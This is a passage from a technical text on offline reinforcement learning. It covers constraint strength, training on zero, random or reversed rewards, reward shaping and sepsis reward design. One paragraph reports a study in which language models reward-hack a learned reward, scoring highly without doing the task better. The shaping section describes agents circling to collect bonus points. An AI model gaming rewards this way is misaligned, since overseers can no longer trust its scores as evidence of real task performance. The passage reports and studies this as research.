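The logged actions were the same in both columns. The coarser labels probably helped Decision Transformer because they marked expert trajectories for it to imitate. However, CQL scored higher on the medium-replay data with the coarse labels, 72.0 to Decision Transformer's 66.3.

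### One improvement step or several

Most of these algorithms alternate between estimating the values of the current policy and improving the policy. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tried stopping after the first round. They estimated the values of the behavior policy and improved on it once, subject to a constraint.

This simple method often did better than the more elaborate ones. With the same code and the same type of KL penalty, the one-step version scored 83.3 on Hopper medium and 55.6 on HalfCheetah medium, while the fully iterative version scored 54.2 and 47.4. Random data were an exception. On HalfCheetah random, the one-step version scored 6.9 and the iterative version 16.3.

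Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the failures by treating each estimation error as a small extra reward. A policy improved repeatedly against the same data learns to collect these false rewards, which tend to be largest where data are scarce, while a policy improved only once has little chance to do so. When the log covers the alternatives well, the errors are smaller, and further rounds of improvement can spread useful information about distant rewards.

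One-step methods estimate an action's value by assuming that the behavior policy chooses all later actions, so they undervalue actions that lead to high reward only when better actions follow. Kostrikov and colleagues found that these methods did very poorly on the ant mazes for this reason.

In September 2026, Choi and colleagues kept TD3+BC's repeated value updates but split the policy's move away from the logged data into stages. The first policy stays close to the logged actions, the second stays close to the first, and so on, and only the last is deployed. They compared this method with ordinary TD3+BC on nine D4RL datasets, using 18 settings of the total step size T, where a larger T means a weaker constraint.

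| Total step size T | TD3+BC, one stage | Four stages |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 2.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 12 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

For T above 1.5, TD3+BC's average score fell below 20 in 53.7% of the combinations of dataset and setting, compared with 25.0% for the four-stage version. Its advantage was much smaller when both methods used a well-chosen T. When Choi and colleagues picked T on two of the simulated bodies and tested it on the third, the four-stage version averaged 78.4 and the one-stage version 74.8.

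Moving the reference point does not explain the gain. In a control experiment, each later policy stayed close to the first policy instead of its predecessor, and the average score was 0.73 points higher than with a moving reference, a difference well within the uncertainty. The effect of moving the reference varied widely, from 24.9 points better on Hopper medium to 32.8 points worse on HalfCheetah expert.

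A more likely explanation is that the first policy, which supplies the actions for the value targets, takes only a quarter of the total step. This first policy stayed closer to the logged actions than TD3+BC did, while the final policy moved farther from them than the first. This would let an algorithm learn values under a tight constraint and act under a looser one, although Choi and colleagues did not show that the values were more accurate.

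With a KL penalty and fixed, exact Q-values, splitting one policy update into several smaller ones would not change the result. Four steps at τ = 1 multiply β by exp(Q) four times, which gives the same 86% as one step at τ = 0.25. An action with zero probability under β still has zero probability after any number of steps.

### Too loose or too tight

A loose constraint allows larger errors in the value estimates. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a lower bound on the value network's training error that grows with the squared distance between the learned policy and the behavior policy. A tight constraint keeps the errors small, but the learned policy then continues to copy past behavior, including actions whose value estimates correctly show them to be mistakes.

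The right constraint strength varies with the task and the scale of the rewards, according to *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026). In the KL solution, multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing τ by 10, so recording rewards in cents instead of dimes can remove most of a logged habit from the learned policy. Some algorithms, including TD3+BC, rescale the values to reduce this problem.

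Which algorithm works best also depends on the quality of the logged behavior. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented the leading algorithms of the time and found that none was best on both random and expert data. They attribute this to differences in how strongly the algorithms assume that the logged behavior is optimal. Changing the settings that control this assumption also caused the largest swings in performance.

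A constraint that suits the original conditions may fail when they change. If a worn motor delivers only half the torque that the policy commands, the robot could compensate by commanding twice as much, but a log from healthy robots may contain no such commands. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) argue that a policy confined to actions near those in the log cannot generally learn to compensate this way. They train offline first, then remove the constraint and continue training online with simulated faults.

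Staying close to the log does not guarantee steady performance. Fujimoto and Gu found that the scores of offline-trained policies varied widely from one episode to the next, even when the policies were deterministic. Online TD3's scores varied much less. They suspect that the offline policies reach states that the log does not cover, which a constraint on actions does not fully prevent.

### When to use behavior cloning instead

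Behavior cloning is the better choice when the logged decisions are consistently good. Using the rewards can then improve the policy only a little, and errors in the value estimates can make it worse. This happened in the food-gathering environment described earlier, where behavior cloning beat CQL on a log of mostly expert behavior. Cloning also makes sense when the reward labels are unreliable, or when nobody can test policies before use to tune the strength of the constraint.

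Some of cloning's poor results come from the kind of policy researchers trained. The standard version predicts a single bell curve over actions, so it averages two different behaviors. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) compares it with diffusion and consistency models, which can represent several behaviors separately. On Hopper medium, cloning scored 52.9 with the bell curve, 65.3 with a diffusion model and 71.7 with a consistency model. The latter two beat TD3+BC, which scored 59.3, but the best offline RL method reached 95.4.

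A better model of the log does not help if most of the logged behavior is bad. In the 90/10 example, a perfect clone takes the worse action nine times in ten. *Expert or not?* (2025) makes the same point about logs that mix expert behavior with behavior irrelevant to the task. An algorithm that uses the reward has a clear advantage on such logs if the reward and the value estimates are accurate enough to distinguish the two.

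In medicine, it is hard to establish that reinforcement learning outperforms simpler baselines. Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records and found that random treatment policies sometimes scored higher than policies from reinforcement learning, depending on the reward and the evaluation method. They recommend comparing every reinforcement learning policy with both random choices and supervised learning, which many earlier studies had not done.

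## Why wrong reward labels can still produce good behavior

If an algorithm keeps the learned policy close enough to the logged behavior, the reward labels may have little influence on the result. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this while looking for datasets on which to test methods that learn a reward function from human preferences. They first checked which offline RL benchmarks needed a reward by replacing every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and training as usual. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) contains the same check.

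On HalfCheetah medium, advantage-weighted regression reached an average return of 4,096 with the true rewards and 3,898 with zeros. On Hopper medium-replay, the constant average reward did slightly better than the true rewards, 1,127 to 1,046. In a medium-sized maze, however, zeros cut the return from 134.6 to 34.5, below the 44.8 of a random policy. As in the ant mazes, the logged trips went to other destinations, so copying them does not teach a policy to head for the goal.

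Shin and colleagues point out that many offline algorithms resemble behavior cloning, and that advantage-weighted regression becomes behavior cloning when all rewards are zero. This explains why a policy trained with zero rewards can match the logged behavior, but not why it would do better. In some of their comparisons, the algorithm also did poorly with both the true and the wrong rewards. On HalfCheetah expert, its return was only 468 with the true rewards, so the 493 it reached with zeros means little.

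### Zero, random and reversed rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that policies trained on wrong rewards could still do much better than the logged behavior. They trained on each dataset with four sets of rewards: the true rewards, all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards multiplied by −1. In Hopper, the true reward is 1 point for every step the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The reversed version therefore penalizes the robot for staying upright and moving forward.

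Li and colleagues tested five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using about 16,000 training runs. Three of the algorithms were CQL, IQL and Decision Transformer. The other two, ATAC and PSPI, train a value function to give the current policy the lowest rating that is plausible given the logged data, and train the policy to do well even under that rating. Each result is an average over ten training runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

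Here are some of the D4RL scores. All of them measure performance under the true reward, whatever labels the algorithm trained on:

| Dataset | Algorithm | Behavior cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | ATAC | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium | IQL | 53.3 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay | ATAC | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
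| Hopper medium-replay | PSPI | 26.7 | 101.4 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| Walker2d medium | ATAC | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d medium | CQL | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium | ATAC | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | ATAC | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | ATAC | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the Hopper medium dataset, ATAC scored higher with any of the wrong rewards than with the true ones, and almost 40 points higher than behavior cloning. Runs in that dataset last 457 steps on average before the robot falls or the episode ends. The policies ATAC learned from wrong rewards stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed. On HalfCheetah, ATAC with wrong rewards scored about the same as cloning on the medium dataset and much lower than cloning on medium-expert.

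PSPI's score of 31.0 on Hopper medium-replay shows that the wrong reward still affected the policy's behavior. The policy trained on reversed rewards stayed upright for all 1,000 steps, and 31 is roughly what a hopper scores on D4RL's scale for standing still that long. Among the ways of staying upright, the reversed reward is highest for the one with the least forward motion. The medium-replay log, which comes from a mix of policies, apparently contains enough data on standing still for PSPI to learn it. The medium log apparently has too little, since PSPI scored 89.4 there with the same reversed reward.

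CQL's failure on Walker2d medium probably has little to do with the rewards. For the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the final step of every episode that ended in a fall. When they removed these steps but kept the true rewards, CQL scored 2.1, about the same as with zero rewards. Removing the steps also accounts for much of ATAC's gain with zero rewards on Hopper random. ATAC scored 5.6 on the original log, 18.8 with the steps removed and true rewards, and 22.6 with the steps removed and zero rewards.

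Li and colleagues also tuned every algorithm except Decision Transformer, which has no setting for pessimism. They tuned separately for each dataset and each kind of reward by testing candidate policies in the simulator under the true reward, so a user without a simulator should expect lower scores.

For each robot-arm task, the log contained 10 runs of a scripted controller and 100 runs of the same controller with random noise added. When inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards, 88% with all rewards set to zero and 92% with reversed rewards, compared with 58% for behavior cloning. When opening a drawer, it succeeded 72% of the time with true rewards but only 35% with zero rewards, compared with 88% for behavior cloning. Decision Transformer performed almost the same with every kind of reward, perhaps because it does not explicitly maximize returns.

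### Why staying within the log can be enough

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as the opposite of exploration, because it encourages a policy to stay within the current data distribution. Li and colleagues make this precise. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody programmed the constraint into it:

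maximize V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Here r̃ is the reward in the log, whether right or wrong, and V_r̃(π) is the expected return of policy π under that reward. The cost c(s, a) is 1 if the state-action pair is outside the support of the log and 0 otherwise. V_c(π) adds up these costs over time, so it is 0 only if the policy never leaves the support. The reward affects only the choice among policies that meet this condition. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the support the "survival instinct" of offline RL.

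The proof uses the fact that the log contains rewards only for logged actions, so many reward functions agree with all of the labels and differ elsewhere. One of these functions assigns a huge penalty to every unlogged action. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible under all of these functions, including that one, so the policy has to stay within the support of the data.

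This requires more than choosing a logged action in every state. A logged action can lead to a state where the recording stopped, and every action from there is unlogged. Behavior cloning will take an action that leads to such a state if the action is common in the data. A pessimistic algorithm gives these states a low value and passes that value backward, so the policy avoids the actions that lead to them.

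Avoiding dead ends produces good behavior only if bad behavior is what leads to them. In Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends early when the robot falls, so longer runs usually have higher returns. Li and colleagues call this length bias. It is strong in Hopper medium, where return is almost proportional to length, and weaker in the medium-replay sets. All HalfCheetah runs last exactly 1,000 steps, so length doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. This is also true of the HalfCheetah expert set, but nearly all the behavior in its support is expert, so a policy that stays within that support still does well.

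### A grid with a key and lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a five-by-five grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. The log contains 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a single run into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there at a reward of 0 until the 20 steps run out.

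Behavior cloning copied the most common behavior in the data and went into the lava, for an average return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm, earned the best possible return, 0.92, whether it was trained on the true rewards or on any of the three kinds of wrong rewards.

PEVI works backward from the last step. If the log contains no action for a state at a given time, PEVI gives that state a very low value. Suppose this value is −20 (an invented number, and PEVI also makes a small deduction for rare actions, which the table leaves out). The two logged routes then have these estimated values:

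| Reward labels | Route into the lava | Route to the key |
|---|---|---|
| true | about −21 | 0.92 |
| zero | −20 | 0 |
| reversed | about −19 | −0.92 |

Under the reversed labels, touching lava earns 2 points more than reaching the key. But the route into the lava also ends in a state without data, which carries a 20-point penalty, so reaching the key scores higher in every row.

Whether wrong rewards do any harm can depend on a one-step difference in the time-out rule. Li and colleagues stopped any run one step before the 20-step limit if it had not reached the key, so only successful runs could last all 20 steps. They note that the log would lose its positive bias if other runs could last as long as successful ones.

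The robot-arm results depend on a similar choice. In the original Meta-World, every episode lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds. Li and colleagues changed this so that success ends the episode and counts as staying at the goal forever, while failures still time out after 500 steps. They say that data from the unmodified environment would generally have no positive bias.

### The theorem and its conditions

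A log has a positive data bias if staying within its support already leads to good results under the true reward. Li and colleagues define this bias relative to a set of possible reward labels. A log is 1/ε-positively biased if, for every reward function in the set, even the worst policy that solves the constrained problem has a true return within ε of the best possible, so a smaller ε means a stronger bias. For policies that solve the problem only approximately, the gap may grow in proportion to the approximation error.

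Let r be the true reward, π* the best policy under it, and π̂ the policy learned from the wrong rewards. The theorem states that, with high probability,

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι)

The notation O(ι) stands for a term at most proportional to ι, which is itself the sum of three parts:

ι = δ + κ(δ) + (an error that vanishes as the dataset grows)

The number δ is a small tolerance for leaving the support, and κ(δ) is the most additional logged reward that a policy could collect by using this tolerance. The theorem has these conditions:

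- The log covers the best policy, so the concentrability coefficient C(π*) is finite. It must also cover the policy that solves the constrained problem.
- The reward labels lie between −1 and 1.
- The log is 1/ε-positively biased for the set of rewards in question.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough for the chosen δ.
- κ(δ) shrinks to 0 as δ does, so that a tiny departure from the support cannot bring a large gain.

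The last condition always holds in tasks with a fixed number of steps. With 20 steps and labels between −1 and 1, the total reward lies between −20 and 20, so a policy can gain at most 40 by leaving the support. A penalty of 41 for each unlogged action therefore exceeds this gain, whatever the labels are. In this case κ(δ) is at most 41δ. If δ = 0.001 and the dataset is very large, ι is about 0.042, and the theorem also guarantees that the policy leaves the support in at most 4.2% of runs.

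Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms can be made pessimistic enough, at least when there are finitely many states and actions. Their proofs do not cover CQL, IQL or Decision Transformer, and do not address the difficulty of finding the right policy by training a neural network.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses the same property of PEVI to analyze logs in which only some steps have reward labels. Because pessimism keeps the policy within the support of the data, one part of the paper's error bound depends only on the recorded states and actions, not on which steps are labeled.

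Positive bias is different from having expert data. If an expert makes a terrible decision once in 1,000 steps, behavior cloning will copy the expert well and rarely make that decision. But the terrible action is still inside the support used in the theorem, so a wrong reward can make it the preferred choice. Conversely, the Hopper medium log has a strong positive bias even though it comes from a mediocre policy.

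### Putting a number on the bias

Li and colleagues propose an estimate based on the wrong-reward experiments:

estimated positive bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

The estimate is J*/(J* − J_worst), where J* approximates the best possible return and J_worst is the lowest true return among the three policies trained on zero, random and reversed rewards. If J* is 100, the estimate is 100/20 = 5 when the worst policy scores 80, and 100/90 ≈ 1.1 when it scores 10. If the worst policy reaches J*, the estimate is infinite.

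With ATAC's scores and J* = 100, the estimate is 11.8 for Hopper medium, 3.7 for Walker2d medium, 1.9 for Hopper medium-replay, 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium-expert, and infinite for Hopper expert.

The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the log. On Hopper expert, CQL's worst score of 0.7 gives an estimate of 1.01, while ATAC gives an infinite estimate for the same data. The estimate also covers only three wrong rewards. A reward that favored one particular bad habit in the log might do more damage, so the true bias may be weaker than the estimate. Finally, measuring J_worst means running policies trained on wrong rewards and scoring them by the true one, which is easy in a simulator but cannot be done in an intensive-care unit. Li and colleagues leave measuring the bias without training policies first to future research.

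### Benchmark scores that do not depend on the reward

A high score on a log with strong positive bias may come from the reward, the log or both, and the score alone does not show which. Li and colleagues therefore suggest training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. In the table above, ATAC's 84.8 on Hopper medium is no evidence that it made good use of the reward, since it scored higher without one. Its 91.5 on HalfCheetah medium-expert is much better evidence, because its scores with wrong rewards were all below 50.

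The problem is most serious for research on learned rewards, where researchers treat a good policy as evidence of a good reward model. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that D4RL is unsuitable for evaluating reward models, although most earlier work on learning rewards from logged preferences used it. They built new datasets and used the three wrong rewards to check that a policy could not succeed on them without a good reward. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, still use D4RL but report scores for both zero rewards and true rewards.

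Without such a control, a result can be hard to interpret. *SR-Reward* (2025) reports that policies trained on the true reward did not do significantly better than policies trained on a reward learned from 10 to 500 expert demonstrations from D4RL. The learned reward may have been as good as the true one, but almost any reward might have done as well on expert data.

Outside these benchmarks, there is some evidence that some algorithms depend on the labels more than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trained policies to brake for pedestrians who step out from behind an obstacle. Zero labels disrupted training with IQL and CQL more than with BPPO, an algorithm that does not pass value estimates backward from step to step. The paper suggests that errors from the zero labels accumulate as value estimates are passed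 backward. The comparison uses rewards during training, which are an imperfect measure of how well the final policies brake.

### Varied data make the reward matter more

Researchers often recommend collecting data that are as varied as possible. More variety can improve the best policy an algorithm can find when the reward is correct, but it also brings more bad policies within the data's support, and an algorithm trained on a wrong reward may select one of them.

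PSPI's results on Hopper show both effects. With true rewards, its score rose from 94.5 on the medium log to 101.4 on the medium-replay log, while with reversed rewards it fell from 89.4 to 31.0. On HalfCheetah, ATAC with zero rewards scored 92.4 on the expert log but only 46.4 on the medium-expert log, even though half of the medium-expert data comes from experts.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of variety, because the medium-replay log is also smaller and of lower average quality. But lower quality alone does not explain the HalfCheetah result, because behavior cloning scored 67.9 on the same medium-expert data. The added variety hurt CQL less. With zero rewards, CQL scored 81.2 on that log, slightly more than its 75.2 with true rewards.

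A narrow log of good behavior may therefore be a better choice than a broad one when the reward labels are in doubt. This is consistent with the factory-scheduling study by van Remmerden and colleagues, where random data lost their advantage when the researchers changed the rewards.

### When the log works against a correct reward

The constraint applies to correct rewards too. If nothing in the data's support serves the user's aim, a pessimistic algorithm will not find a policy that does. Li and colleagues warn that a log's bias may conflict with the user's intentions, in which case even the correct reward would not produce the intended behavior. Their examples are gender and racial biases in recorded decisions, which new reward labels cannot easily correct. They did not test such a log, and the theorem does not apply to it, because the theorem requires the log to cover the best policy.

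Length bias can also produce bad behavior. For example, in a log of support calls, recording might stop as soon as the customer's problem is solved, without the call being marked as complete. The reward is correct, with +1 for solving the problem and 0 otherwise. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a value of −10 to a state with no recorded continuation. With γ = 0.9, solving the problem is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, while keeping the customer on the line is worth 0 as long as the log contains further talk. The learned policy will therefore avoid solving the problem. Marking the call as complete and giving it a future value of 0 would fix this, since solving the problem would then be worth 1.

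Deleting failed runs from a log can remove a useful bias. Suppose the warehouse log had kept the first step of each of the 40 deleted emergency-stop runs, with nothing after the stop. Half of the center-aisle runs would then lead to a dead end. With all rewards set to zero, dead ends valued at −10, and finished deliveries not counted as dead ends, the center aisle is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5 and the outer aisle 0. The robot would take the outer aisle even without a reward for it. With the 40 runs deleted, every logged trip through the center aisle ends at the desk, so pessimism about dead ends no longer favors the outer aisle.

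Li and colleagues also claim that offline RL is "intrinsically safe" if the log contains only safe states and some safe policy stays within the log's support. This claim is limited because the theory assumes that the logged next states reflect what really happens after an action. Deleting whole runs because of how they ended violates that assumption, but deleting only the dangerous steps does not, because the step before the danger stays in the log and leads to a dead end.

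Li and colleagues tried the second kind of deletion on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks. They removed every step that incurred a safety cost, then ran ATAC and PSPI without any other safety measure. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialized safety algorithm for each task, trained on the full data, stayed within the limit on 7. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

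Any protection the log provides may also end when training continues online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models trained for reasoning, first on fixed data with a penalty for departing from a reference model, then online against a learned reward. The paper reports that stronger penalties in the first stage led to more reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores from the learned reward without doing the task better. This failure occurs when the model's outputs are unlike the data used to train the reward model. For this kind of failure, the result contradicts the usual assumption that a stronger penalty in the first stage makes the second stage safer.

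## What reward labels measure and where they stop being valid

If a log contains both good and bad behavior, the reward labels have to separate the two. People choose what these labels measure, sometimes years after recording ended, and they can rewrite the reward column without changing the recorded states and actions. Only some of these rewrites change which policy is best.

### Bonuses for progress

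A reward that arrives only at the end of a task gives an algorithm little to learn from, so engineers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example in which an agent riding a bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 points at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth earns 1 point per round trip. Without discounting, the agent earns more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen cites, an agent with a similar bonus drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

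Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward of each step

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over a trajectory of T steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

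F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the last state has a potential of 0, every trajectory from the same starting state loses the same amount. The value of each action therefore becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of bonus guarantees this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking of policies by return.

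In the warehouse, suppose the potential is 0 at the shelf, 3 at the north end of the outer aisle, 6 at the south end, 9 at the desk with a box, and 0 after unloading. Run A then receives bonuses of 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and −9, which add up to 0 after discounting. A flat bonus of 3 points for each step toward the desk has a different effect, because the longer route contains more such steps:

| Reward | Return of run A (outer aisle) | Return of run B (center aisle) |
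|---|---|---|
| original | 4.58 | 8 |
| original plus potential-based bonus | 4.58 | 8 |
| original plus 3 per step toward the desk | 12.71 | 11 |

Truncation is one of two features of logged data that can break the guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks with finite episodes, the potential of every terminal state must be 0. The recording of run C stops at the north end of the aisle, where the potential is 3. If the algorithm treats this as the end of the task, run C's return will be 0.9⁶ × 3 = 1.59 points too high.

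The other is missing actions. Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ(s). In offline learning with a table of estimates, an action that nobody took keeps its initial value. Suppose that value is 0, nobody turned into the loading bay from the south end of the aisle, and driving on from there is worth 8. A potential of 6 reduces the value of driving on to 2, which is still above the 0 for turning into the bay. A potential of 10 would reduce it to −2, and the robot would turn into the bay.

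### Relabeling old data for a new task

People can reuse a log for a task its makers did not have in mind by computing new rewards from the recorded states and actions, as the single-task versions of OGBench do. This works only if the log records everything the new reward depends on. The warehouse log, for example, does not record where people were, so nobody could use it to compute a penalty for driving close to them.

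Sometimes a person has to judge each step, and only a small part of the log has labels. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried setting every missing reward to zero, after shifting the scale so that zero is the lowest possible reward. Many of these labels are wrong, but the extra data reduce the error that comes from having few examples. The cost appears in their performance guarantee as a reward bias:

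bias = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ (d_log(s, a) − d_π(s, a)) × (1 − f(s, a)) × r(s, a)

Here d_log and d_π are how often a state-action pair appears in the log and how often the learned policy visits it, f is the fraction of the pair's examples that have a label, and r is the true reward. The bias grows when the learned policy avoids high-reward actions that are mostly unlabeled.

For example, suppose one action earns a reward of 2 and another earns 1, with 10 labeled examples of each. Adding 90 unlabeled examples of the better action, all marked zero, lowers its average label to 0.2, so it looks worse than the other action. If both actions instead get 90 such examples, the averages are 0.2 and 0.1, and the better action still ranks first.

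Yu and colleagues expect that giving unlabeled data a reward of zero will do little harm when that data comes from the same distribution as the labeled data. They also expect it to work when a small set of good labeled data is combined with a large set of poor unlabeled data, whose true rewards are low anyway. The method also suits long tasks, because the error from having few examples grows with the square of the task length, while the reward bias grows only in proportion to the length.

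They tested this on Hopper with 10,000 labeled steps and about a million unlabeled ones. Scores are averages over ten training runs:

| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Both, missing rewards set to zero | Both, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
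| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |

Adding medium data to expert data lowered the score, but labeling the added data with true rewards did no better than labeling it with zeros, so the zero labels did not cause the drop. They did cause one when random unlabeled data was added to labeled medium data, where true rewards raised the score and zeros cut it by two-thirds. Keeping only the unlabeled steps with high conservative value estimates brought the score back up to 33.2.

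Labeling the unlabeled data with zero reward worked almost perfectly when that data came from an expert. An algorithm that stays close to the log copies frequent actions even if their labels are low. In the example with 90 unlabeled examples of the better action, the KL-constrained policy with τ = 1 still chooses that action 82% of the time. Policies can also do well on Hopper when all the rewards are wrong, so these results may overstate how well zero labels work.

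The ant mazes are a harder test. On the medium maze, zero labels raised the score from 17.2 to 82.7, about the same as with true rewards (83.1). Labels from a reward model trained on the labeled steps gave a score of 0. It probably helped that zero is the correct label for nearly every step in a maze that gives a reward only at the goal. Yu and colleagues also argue that zeros can only underrate a step, whereas a learned reward model overrates some steps, and the policy learns to favor those. Learned labels worked better for closing a door with a robot arm, where the policy succeeded 99.3% of the time with them and 12.3% with zeros.

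### Rewards for treating sepsis

Even a reward for survival, the obvious goal in intensive care, needs a cutoff date. Early work on sepsis counted deaths within 90 days. On clinical advice, Luo and colleagues instead counted deaths in the hospital, to tie the outcome more closely to the treatment. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, count only deaths before discharge from intensive care. They argue that a policy penalized for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilizing and discharging patients is a mistake. But their cutoff also gives the full reward for discharging a patient who dies on the ward the next day.

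A survival reward also arrives only once per patient. Many researchers therefore add clinical scores that change from step to step. Luo and colleagues compared three designs on the same patient records:

- **Mortality:** +100 for survival and −100 for death at the last step, and 0 before that.
- **Organ failure:** a reward based on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and on lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply. Survival adds 15 at the last step and death subtracts 15.
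- **Early warning:** minus the NEWS2 score, a measure of acute illness, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Death subtracts 1 more at the last step.

Leaving out the final outcome, the organ-failure reward at each step is

r = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate) − 0.025 (if SOFA is unchanged and above 0)

Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so large changes in lactate change the reward little more than moderate ones do. A 1-unit rise in lactate lowers the reward by 1.52 points, about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the scale.

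The lactate term has the same flaw as the bicycle bonus. If lactate rises by 2 in one step and falls by 1 in each of the next two, the patient is back at the starting level, but the labels add up to −1.93 + 1.52 + 1.52 = +1.12, before discounting. Survival is worth 30 points more than death, so this extra reward would rarely outweigh that difference. It could still determine which of two treatments with similar survival rates scores higher.

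In the early-warning design, by contrast, the step-by-step scores can easily outweigh survival. Without discounting, a hypothetical patient who survives 18 steps with an average score of 0.2 has a return of −3.6, while one who dies after three steps with a score of 0.8 has a higher return, −3.4. The clinicians' average return on the test data was −4.39, and death can account for at most 1 point of that.

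Luo and colleagues counted how often each policy came first in more than 17,000 evaluations, which covered ten policies, three rewards, nine metrics and 13 patient groups, with five runs each. Plain Q-learning with neural networks came first most often under the early-warning reward, and CQL did under the mortality reward. Under the organ-failure reward, supervised learning came first more often than any reinforcement learning policy.

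Luo and colleagues used each reward both to train the policies and to score them, so their comparison does not show which reward would save more patients. The policy that scored best under the early-warning reward agreed little with the clinicians' treatments, with an F1 score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for supervised learning. The choice of reward also affected how accurately the algorithm estimated values. Under the mortality and organ-failure rewards, the largest errors clustered among the highest estimates, which Luo and colleagues attribute to a failure to predict who would survive. The smoother early-warning reward did not produce this pattern.

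Potential-based bonuses would avoid the lactate problem, but they preserve whatever the original reward asks for. Xu and colleagues point out that this helps only if mortality already defines ideal treatment. Survival at the cost of needless, invasive treatment is not ideal, so they drop the mortality reward and use

r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λ × (cost of the treatment)

where Φ is high when vital signs and laboratory values are normal and recent. Because the potentials cancel along the way, this pays for good readings at the last recorded step, minus the cost of treatment. The last potential must not be 0 here. If it were, only the cost would remain, and the best policy would be to give no treatment.

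*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines a smoothed SOFA score with a penalty for vasopressors, and tracks lactate separately as a safety measure. The separate measure prevents a better SOFA score from hiding a lactate problem.

Xu and colleagues have a language model write many candidate reward functions, then select among them partly by how well each function's total reward over a logged trajectory correlates with survival and stable SOFA scores. They report estimated returns 60% to 77% above the clinicians' on three treatment tasks. Both the estimates and the correlation come from logs of patients whom clinicians treated, and the correlation may not hold under a policy that treats patients differently.

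### When a good fit to the log is not enough

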